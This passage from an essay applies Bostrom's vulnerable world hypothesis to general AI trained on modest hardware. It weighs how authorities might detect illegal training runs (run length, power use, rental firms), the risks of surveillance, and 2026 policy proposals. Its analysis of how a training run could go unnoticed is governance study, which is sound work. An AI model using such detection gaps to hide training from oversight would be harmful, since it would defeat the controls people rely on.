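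The table applies this to the worked example of a brain-like algorithm that needs about 6×10²² FLOP. A single card could finish in a reasonable time only with the further 100-fold saving that Byrnes did not justify. The power figures come from the manufacturers' ratings and leave out cooling and other equipment.

| Hardware | Length of the run | Power used by the chips | Who is best placed to notice |
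|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090, with the 100-fold saving | 88 days | 0.45 kilowatts | Other people in the house |
| Ten H100s in an office | About ten weeks | 7 kilowatts | Whoever sold the chips |
| 1,000 rented RTX 4090s | Nine days | 450 kilowatts | The rental company |

Police would have three months to detect a training run on a single card, but there would be almost no visible sign of it. A card running continuously uses about 11 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly what an electric car needs for an average day's driving in the United States, and the whole run would add perhaps $160 to the electricity bill. A company that rents out a cluster knows who the customer is and could stop the job at any moment, but it would have only nine days to notice anything suspicious. With the 100-fold saving, it would have about two hours, so it would need to check the code before the run started.

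In both cases the police would have to act before the training run ended. Byrnes's estimates for the knowledge in a human brain range from 10 to 100 gigabytes, and a file of that size fits on a cheap memory stick. Once the owner had hidden a few copies, seizing the computer would achieve very little.

How easily anyone could detect AI training at home depends on how much hardware it needs, which is unresolved. One reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that a gaming card reaches its full speed only on large, dense blocks of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. The reader argued that a card running a brain-like network would spend most of its time fetching data from memory. It would have to read about 10¹⁴ bytes a second to keep up with a brain but can read only about 10¹², so running one brain at human speed would take about 100 cards. On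 that assumption, putting an AI through twenty years of learning in three months would take about 8,000 cards, which would be too many to hide in a bedroom and would use as much electricity as about 3,000 American homes.

A computer engineer in the same discussion estimated that a synapse-by-synapse copy of the brain would need 960 A100s, costing $24 million, mainly because of the memory required. Byrnes answered the first objection with his comparison between GPT-3 and the cortex. He told the engineer that a program need not imitate every synapse, because a hundred neurons might work together as a unit that something much simpler on a chip could replace. Home training would be fairly easy to detect if Byrnes is wrong, but if he is right, detecting it would probably require monitoring inside the computer.

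Monitoring inside the computer would have to distinguish dangerous training from everything else. People already run graphics cards day and night to render films, simulate proteins or train small, harmless models. Suppose a million households own a suitable card, 1 per cent of them run it continuously for innocent reasons, and ten are training a general AI. Inspectors who visited every house with a busy card would disturb a thousand innocent people for each guilty one. A test that caught 99 per cent of the guilty and wrongly accused 1 per cent of the innocent would reduce this to about ten innocent people for each guilty one. Bostrom thinks the public would accept a much higher ratio after a catastrophe, but nobody can build such a test yet because nobody knows what the algorithm looks like. Software that could recognize an unfamiliar learning method from its code might itself have to be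 close to general AI.

### How many could slip through

The amount of surveillance required depends on how much harm one owner can do. Suppose that 50,000 people try to train a general AI illegally, and that any one of them who succeeded would cause devastation. To keep the chance of missing even one below 5 per cent, the authorities could miss only about one attempt in a million. Bostrom has this kind of standard in mind when he demands "virtually perfect reliability" against a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release.

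If each system instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing devastation, looser policing would help a great deal. Stopping 90 per cent of the developers would reduce the chance of at least one disaster from more than 99 per cent to about 39 per cent, and stopping 99 per cent would reduce it to about 5 per cent. Bostrom makes a similar point about his "worse global warming" scenario, in which the authorities can let a few polluters slip through and punish them later. With general AI, punishing a developer who had caused a disaster would come too late to prevent it, but the threat of punishment could still deter many others who would have taken the risk for money or convenience.

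The case for a full Panopticon is strongest if nearly every home-trained AI would be both hostile and powerful, as Byrnes expects, or if general AI made it easy to produce something like that biological agent. It is weaker if most systems would be harmless and a few would go badly wrong. The world could be vulnerable to general AI in both cases, but the second would call for oversight more like tax inspections than constant surveillance through cameras worn around the neck.

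Watching for people with murderous intentions would not be enough in either case. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to worldwide surveillance partly because not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a fair objection to watching everybody to find terrorists, but it is much weaker for general AI, because careless people could easily outnumber malicious ones and a list of suspicious individuals would leave out most of the people who might cause a catastrophe.

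### One unwilling state

Perfect policing in most countries would not protect the world from a black ball in the others. Bostrom returns to the example of the biological agent and says it would be unacceptable for even one state to control its citizens too loosely. That state might be a decent one that values personal freedom very highly or has a constitution that protects privacy. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that it would put the rest of the world in far greater danger.

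The United Nations has 193 member states. If each independently had a 99 per cent chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them would cooperate would be only about 14 per cent. States do not decide independently, and powerful ones can put pressure on weak ones, but the history of nuclear weapons is discouraging. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. States that sign a treaty may also break it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them.

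A country that refused to restrict general AI might profit from refusing, as some countries do from low taxes or lax shipping rules. Developers could move there or rent its computers from abroad. If they did neither, the country's refusal would matter less. In the earlier example, 50 careless developers among 50,000 created a total risk of about 40 per cent. If only 500 of the 50,000 lived in the country that refused, and everyone else obeyed the rules, the risk would fall to about 0.5 per cent. One such country would therefore weaken the system, but it could defeat it only if a single AI were enough to cause devastation, or if the country attracted everyone whom other countries had stopped.

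Bostrom's remedy is a global institution that can compel every state to take part. He notes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would also suffice in theory. He doesn't say this would be fair or legitimate, and trying it against a nuclear-armed state that refused would be very dangerous.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

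Bostrom thinks that if governments wait for a black ball to appear before doing something as drastic as building the Panopticon, they could be too late. He imagines that a leading laboratory published a paper last week, and that a popular blogger is now uploading an explanation of how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have days or even hours to respond, but the Panopticon would take many years to build.

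International agreement can take even longer. Negotiators have to explain the problem, answer objections and work out the details, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. The Cold War superpowers knew for decades that they could destroy each other, yet they disarmed only partly. Bostrom's best counterexample is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Chemists first warned about the damage in 1974, scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the treaty in 1987. It seems to have helped a lot that the evidence was visible and that only a few companies made the chemicals and could sell substitutes.

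General AI might not allow even two years. If Byrnes is right that at most 30 person-years of work separate the first impressive results from superintelligence, sixty people who could divide the work evenly would finish within six months. The early results might also persuade more researchers to join than to stop, and experts might disagree about what the results meant until it was too late to act.

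In theory, governments could build the whole surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", since anyone who later took control would only have to switch it on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home. Officials might use them only with a warrant for years, but the cameras would be hard to get rid of and would give enormous power to a panicked or malicious government.

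People have had this fear about much milder measures. *Fear of panoptic surveillance* examines how Israelis reacted online when their security service tracked mobile phones to control COVID-19. Opponents predicted that the tracking would outlast the need for it. One wrote that a government that gets used to such means of control will not give them up. These comments show what people feared rather than what happened. Still, a government that wanted a far more intrusive system would have to overcome the same distrust without an epidemic that everybody could see.

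Bostrom has two replies to the worry that surveillance would make totalitarianism more likely. First, if well-meaning people build a careful system in calm times, they might prevent others from building a worse one in a crisis, which could reduce the risk of totalitarianism overall. Second, even if the system increased that risk, its protection might be worth it. The first reply depends on careful people keeping control of the system. A crisis government that inherited it would already have the cameras and could remove the safeguards.

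### Whether the cure is worse

The usual objection is that surveillance and global governance could do more harm than the dangers they are meant to prevent. Bostrom makes much of this argument himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone and make people afraid to say anything unusual. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, there might never be another country where people could try something better.

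General AI would make such a capture more likely to last. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police willing to obey them. In a note, Bostrom considers a government whose AI police could suppress any resistance and whose robots could replace its workers. Such a government could kill much of its own population without fearing revolt or economic collapse, though he adds that it would often have less reason to.

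The way the VWH defines devastation strengthens the objection. A catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of humanity would qualify, but the survivors could probably rebuild, whereas a world dictatorship might be permanent. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) quotes Bostrom's earlier definition of existential risk, which covers the permanent destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. A permanent dictatorship could meet that definition even if a single devastating event did not. Somebody might consider permanent dictatorship ten times as bad as devastation. On that view, if widely held general AI carried a 30 per cent risk of devastation, a system that removed this risk entirely would be worth having only if it added less than 3 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. Nobody can estimate either risk that precisely, so a person can consistently accept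 the VWH and still reject the Panopticon.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) agrees that people should look for new reasons to want more governance, but says they should look just as hard for new reasons to want less. Bostrom says little about the downsides of stronger governance because he considers them well known. Hanson objects that a world with much stronger governance could also fail in ways nobody has thought of yet. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law" and worries that policies designed around unlikely, extreme scenarios will turn out badly. He would rather improve governance so that people get more of its benefits with fewer of its downsides.

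Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. Many people in technology say they are, but he has never seen data showing this trend for guns, poisons, germs or hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg found that weapons had become enormously more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon is about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47, and the heavier weapons require large support teams.

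This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary progress is steadily making individuals more dangerous. It is weaker evidence against a black ball, which by definition would break the trend. In the easy-nukes scenario, a chart of the harm done by small groups would have looked reassuring until somebody discovered the method. Hanson's demand for data is more useful when applied to AI. If general AI were about to let small groups do the work of large support teams, we should first see signs such as a few people carrying out attacks that used to need a few hundred.

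Hobson and Corry, writing in the journal that published Bostrom's paper, warn that treating every risk as a security threat could make emergency measures permanent. Governments have traditionally taken such measures against threats, which are direct and close. A risk is only a possibility of future harm, and there is no end to possible harms. Hobson and Corry also doubt that anyone could use the new powers on behalf of humanity as a whole. They think a "global security elite" would more likely protect its own interests and call them everyone's. They point out that people have often used violence in the name of humanity and civilization.

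A related complaint is that a hypothesis nobody can test could justify almost any power. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom's paper, because the measures in it become more extreme only as the threat does. One reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another post that criticizes Bostrom's remedy, likewise says that critics often misread him, and that he calls for universal control only for something like the biological agent. Both are right about what Bostrom wrote. But if the strength of the case for surveillance depends on how likely the VWH is, and nobody can measure that, then the people who estimate it have a great deal of power, and some of them may want the surveillance for other reasons.

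Requiring evidence about a particular technology would be safer. Although the vulnerable world hypothesis in general can't be tested, researchers can test many claims about general AI. They can measure how fast training is getting cheaper, how often small developers' systems misbehave and how much AI helps unskilled people do dangerous work. A rule could tie stronger powers to such findings and end those powers if the findings changed. This would address Bostrom's concern about timing only if the findings came early enough.

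Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it is meant to catch. Ćirković proposes that many members of the apocalyptic residual become dangerous because of totalitarianism. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If more surveillance led to creeping totalitarianism, it would radicalize more people, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. If it doubled the apocalyptic residual from one person in a million to two, the system would have to stop half of all attempts to leave the world no worse off. A novel is not evidence that the effect exists or of how large it is, but governments could study it before building a surveillance system.

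Ćirković would rather map possible technologies, so that people could identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part in detail. For AI, a map might show which lines of research lead towards training on modest hardware, but it would show this to everyone who could read it. The people drawing the map would face Szilard's dilemma, because the most useful parts would also be the most dangerous to publish.

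### Surveillance with fewer dangers

Surveillance can be designed so that no single authority has access to everything. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only the information that the job legitimately requires. Applied to AI, a chip might report that it was taking part in a large training run without revealing the code, and inspectors from several countries would all have to agree before anyone looked further. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and still resists abuse, but he leaves open how likely people are to achieve this.

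Nielsen goes further and asks whether surveillance could make people freer. He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible, that a system would suppress catastrophic risks while protecting liberties at least as well as today. He presents it as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thinks helps only if good people build the AI, because if anyone can train one, somebody will leave out the proof. He argues that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing and can stop harm before it happens.

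Nielsen takes some encouragement from existing organizations. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet he is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done to individuals. He doesn't hold them up as models. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among people with different motives and have faced no effective competition, so he thinks there are many obvious improvements that nobody has tried.

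Nielsen's comparison with Apple probably makes surveillance look safer than it is. Apple can't arrest anybody, and its customers can buy a different phone. The system he wants would be a monopoly with the power to stop people, and he lists the lack of a rival as one of the weaknesses of existing systems. Dividing control among several parties would help, but if they had to agree before acting, they might not do so within the two hours a fast training run could take. Nielsen says people should be extremely hesitant to accept a regime like the Panopticon, and he suspects there are alternatives. He leaves the design of a beneficial system for later work.

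### How far the world has got

At the end of 2026, governments were still trying to agree on much weaker measures. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must unite behind the principle that people always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

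Burnham had some evidence that action was urgent. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he saw signs of AI assistance in a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry. Britain's AI Security Institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", and that nothing reliably shows they will work for more powerful systems. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) expects 2027 to be hugely important for AI regulation. But the compact is only a proposal, and most countries are not members of the G20. Even if every member signed and kept to it, it would not give anyone the power to find and stop a small training run.

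The United States had no federal law of this kind either. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals in Congress, none of them law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
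- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These bills concern frontier AI, which at present only large companies can build. Regulators could learn a lot from supervising those companies, including how to recognize dangerous abilities, but they would still have no way of knowing what somebody was training on ten H100 GPUs.

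Global rules take even longer. On 21 November, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The text will have taken at least 15 years, even though armies buy these weapons openly and everyone can see them on a battlefield. By comparison, Byrnes expects somebody to find the brain's learning algorithm in 5 to 25 years.

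Governments can move faster when they are frightened, as they did over the ozone layer. But no proposal under discussion in 2026 comes close to providing the reliable policing or the power over unwilling states that Bostrom says a vulnerable world would need, and the world is still in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

### An exit for AI training alone

The world might not have to leave the semi-anarchic default condition in every respect. Bostrom defines stabilization for one vulnerability at a time. A world that could reliably prevent dangerous training would therefore be stable against home-trained AI, even if it prevented burglary no better than today's world does. Bostrom says it might be prudent to start with partial solutions in the areas where black balls seem most likely. For biotechnology, he suggests tracking important equipment, checking customers and staff, and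 protecting whistleblowers.

Nuclear and chemical weapons inspections are precedents for this. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material in countries that otherwise run their own affairs, and inspectors have verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that states declared. Neither system needed a world government or cameras in people's homes. Both have sometimes failed. North Korea built nuclear weapons, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty that bans them. But the world has been able to live with imperfect enforcement because a nuclear or chemical violation by one state can be terrible without devastating civilization.

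Whether a narrow exit would be enough for AI depends mainly on how much hardware training needs. If it takes 1,000 GPUs, inspectors could concentrate on companies that rent out computers and on buildings that use a lot of power. Most people would never notice, because the inspectors would be watching data centers. If it takes ten H100s, governments would also need a register of who owns such chips, including those already sold, and the right to inspect many offices. That would be a burden, but many countries already register cars and guns.

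If one gaming card is enough to train general AI, monitoring could no longer be narrow. Inspectors would need to know what was running on millions of private computers in every country, and people keep their letters, medical records and political opinions on those machines. Such a system would not film people at home, but it could learn as much about them as the freedom tag would. The political objections to the Panopticon would then apply almost as strongly.

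A narrow system would also have to last until better defenses made it unnecessary, and it would protect people only from the danger it was built for. Bostrom warns that partial measures cover only some scenarios and may be temporary. If governments allowed general AI in licensed data centers, it could still speed up research in biology, chemistry and physics. If that research led to a recipe for ruin, a system that only policed AI training would do nothing to control it.
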